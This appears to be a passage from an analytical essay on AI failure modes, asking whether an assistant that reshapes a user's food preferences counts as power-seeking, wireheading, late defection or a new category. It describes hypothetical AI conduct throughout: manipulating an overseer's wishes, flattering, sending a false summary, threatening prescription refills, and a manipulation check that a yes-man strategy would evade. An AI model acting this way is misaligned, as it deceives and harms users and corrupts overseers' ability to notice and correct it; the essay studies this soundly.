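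Power-seeking also has to be worthwhile overall for the AI. Carlsmith compares the AI to an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company, with an even chance of success. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money if she has to go on the run with it, how much she minds lying and stealing, how bad it would be to get caught, and how happy she is with her current job.

Soothing Alice requires almost none of this. A model can learn to do it through selection on single replies, without ever making a plan. A failed attempt carries little risk, because an unwelcome kind word wouldn't prompt a serious response. The act also looks like kindness, so an assistant with strong scruples about theft and violence might have none about soothing her. Alice therefore has little protection even if Thorstad is right that agents with ordinary scruples won't do terrible things to gain power.

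### Yes-men and fanatics

An AI that deliberately manipulates people may still not gain options by doing so. *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, a short post about AI control, considers an AI that has to satisfy human preferences and can change them. The AI could turn a person into a fanatic for one goal, or into a yes-man who agrees to anything it suggests.

The post describes the AI's objective roughly as follows, where $U$ is the set of goals a person might have, and $I_u$ is 1 if she agrees to goal $u$ and 0 if she doesn't:

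$$R=\sum_{u\in U} I_u\,u$$

An AI that can change its overseer's preferences does best if she comes to care only about the goal it can score highest on. Suppose Alice's assistant could score 6 for healthy meals and 9 for tasty ones. It would do best if she cared only about taste. If the developers had doubled the scale for health, it could score 12 for healthy meals and would do best if she cared only about health. The choice of scale would make no difference to Alice's meals if she cared about only one of these goals and her preferences couldn't be changed.

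The post considers using this sensitivity as a warning sign. If an arbitrary detail of the AI's objective determines what a person ends up wanting, the AI has probably been manipulating them. But turning the person into a yes-man would benefit the AI on either scale and under many other objectives, so the check wouldn't detect it.

An agent that makes its overseer agree to anything gains power, because such an overseer helps it pursue almost any objective, which is close to Carlsmith's definition of power. Making the overseer care only about burgers doesn't count, since that overseer is useful to an agent scored on serving burgers and to few other agents.

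Turner and colleagues' POWER measure also separates manipulation from power-seeking. Suppose there are five kinds of dinner, and the assistant has one chance to shape Alice's tastes before they become fixed. Afterward it can choose any dinner she accepts and keep serving it. Her ratings in this table are invented, and the POWER figures follow from the number of dinners.

| What the assistant does | Dinners she accepts | POWER | Her rating of each dinner |
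|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | 2 | 2/3 | 0.60 |
| Makes her a burger fanatic | 1 | 1/2 | 0.95 |
| Makes her agree to anything | 5 | 5/6 | 0.90 |

An assistant that maximizes her ratings will make her a burger fanatic. It then has less power than if it had left her alone, and no more than if someone had switched it off.

The assistant is now in a better position to achieve its own goal, but that alone doesn't mean it has gained power. If it did, any agent that makes progress would be seeking power, including an electrical grid controller that repairs a cable, and the term would no longer distinguish worrying behavior from ordinary progress.

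The example depends on the assistant having only one chance to change Alice's tastes. If it could switch her between two sets of tastes in a single step, its POWER would be nearly the same with either. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount rate of 0.99, Turner and colleagues prove that the difference is at most 0.01. An assistant that can change her tastes whenever it likes already has a great deal of power over her, and making one change permanent mostly rules out the others.

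Alice endorses everything her assistant did to her, but it isn't obvious whether the assistant changed only her views about food or made her agree to whatever it proposes. One way to find out would be to have it propose something unrelated to food, such as taking over her savings. If she refuses, the assistant has made her easier to please without gaining much control over her. If she agrees without thinking about it, the assistant has gained a good deal of control as well as a five-star rating.

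### Four cases and four failures

Manipulation of overseers is a good test of the claim that an AI agent can go wrong in only four ways. On this view, the agent can seek power, wirehead, or defect late, which means behaving well while it is weak or watched and turning on its overseers once that benefits it. The fourth possibility is that it behaves well throughout and less scrupulous rivals replace it.

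| Case | Does it gain options? | Does it bypass its stated goal? | Does it defect at some moment? | Does it lose to rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing Alice until she prefers burgers | Not if it only makes her a fanatic | Not if the goal is to satisfy her as she is at each step | No | No |
| Sending her a false summary of her meals | Only if the truth would have cost it something | Yes | Not necessarily | No |
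| Threatening her prescription refills | It mainly uses power it already has | Yes | Only if it waited until it controlled them | No |
| Gaining lasting control over her wishes | Yes | Depends on the goal | Only if it waited for the chance | No |

The false summary and the threat both count as wireheading if the assistant's task is to serve Alice. The threat may also be late defection. A clear example would be an assistant that was polite for a year and turned hostile on the day it got control of her prescriptions.

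An assistant is seeking power if it works to gain lasting control over what Alice wants. That control would be much more dangerous over a different overseer, such as the head of a team that decides whether to retrain a model with millions of users.

Competition matters in practice, but it doesn't describe any of these cases. In the live chats that Cheng and colleagues studied, people were more willing to return to the flattering chatbot than to the critical one. If users in general behave that way, an honest assistant may disappear from the market. That would be a failure by elimination for the honest assistant, but we can't infer from it what the surviving one does to Alice.

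None of the four descriptions fits the remaining case, soothing. For example, an assistant might satisfy Alice at each step, as its developers told it to. It behaves the same way on its first day as on its last, whether or not anyone is watching, so it never defects. It has made her keen on burgers but no more willing to hand over her savings.

An assistant like this is somewhat artificial, because most real products depend on their users' approval to stay in use. In a real product, soothing Alice would usually protect at least a few of the assistant's options. But the harm to her doesn't depend on the assistant gaining power. If she had signed a one-year contract that nobody could cancel or renew, soothing her would do nothing to keep the assistant switched on. It would still raise her ratings during the year, and she would still end up with the same diet and the same indifference to her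 health.

### A badly specified goal

The strongest objection to a new category is that the soothing assistant just has a bad goal. Its developers made the mistake of telling it to maximize Alice's satisfaction at each step, and it did. A vacuum robot that dumps dirt and cleans it up again has the same problem, and few people would put its failure in a separate category.

The difference appears when someone tries to correct the mistake. Everyone agrees that the robot's owner wants a clean floor, so a better reward function would measure how clean the floor is. But the Alice who asked for help with her diet and the Alice who is happy with burgers would write different reward functions for the assistant. Learning more about either Alice makes her version more accurate but doesn't show which version to use.

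Carlsmith runs into a milder form of this difficulty when he defines unintended behavior. Designers' intentions may not cover every situation, such as how a robot should react to an asteroid impact. In such cases he thinks it might be better to ask whether the behavior would be unwanted. That works for the asteroid, because one can at least imagine asking the designers, but Alice's answer depends on when one asks her.

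Asking what she would have wanted without the assistant may not settle the matter either, because it isn't fully clear how to define such preferences, as *Optimisation in manipulating humans* notes.

This reply doesn't cover every case of preference tampering. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the person's original and influenced selves both want the agent to do nothing, yet the real-time objective still rewards the agent for influencing them. The objection is correct in that case, because the goal was badly specified. A separate category is needed only where the agent's influence makes versions of the person disagree.

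Developers could also settle the disagreement by choosing a rule, such as counting only the wishes Alice had on her first day. They are entitled to do that, and they may have to. But they would be deciding whose judgment has authority over her life, and improving the reward function doesn't settle that question.

### What a complete list would need

If shaping an overseer's wishes always counted as power-seeking, the list of four failures could stay as it is. But developers would have to look for power-seeking in unfamiliar behavior, because an assistant can soothe its user without doing anything in Carlsmith's other examples, which include hacking, making unauthorized copies of itself and acquiring extra computing resources.

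If it counted as wireheading, the list could also stay as it is, but protecting the reward signal would have to include protecting Alice.

Treating the soothing assistant as a case of a badly specified goal is more awkward, because the list has no entry for badly specified goals. Carlsmith's faulty grid controller, which leaves one town without electricity during certain storms, involves no manipulation and also fits nothing on the list. It gains no options, leaves its reward alone, never turns on its operators and has no rivals. Anyone who accepts this classification has to add a general entry for badly specified goals, which could then cover the soothing assistant.

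A defender of the list could answer that it was meant to cover only failures that might be catastrophic for humanity. Carlsmith gives a reason for this limit. A system that doesn't seek power can do harm only with the power it already has, and it won't resist when people try to stop it, so it is hard to see why they would fail to notice and correct the problem in time.

That reasoning is convincing for the grid, since the people without electricity will complain. It is weaker for the assistant, which does not need to resist correction if Alice no longer wants to correct it. One contented user is not a catastrophe, but a product that changed millions of people in the same way would be changing the people who were supposed to notice the problem, and it could do so without seeking power over any of them.

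*What failure looks like* describes two ways AI could go badly wrong. In one, machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure, which could cause a slow-moving catastrophe. In the other, training produces "greedy" patterns that try to expand their own influence, which can cause sudden breakdowns. An assistant that raises Alice's ratings by changing her tastes resembles the first, and one that sets out to control what she wants resembles the second.

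If the soothing assistant is a separate kind of failure, the list needs a fifth entry, for agents that change the standard their overseers judge them by. This entry would also need its own test, because developers could check the assistant's resources, its reward signal and its behavior when unobserved and find nothing wrong. They would have to compare what Alice wanted before she started using the assistant with what she wants now.
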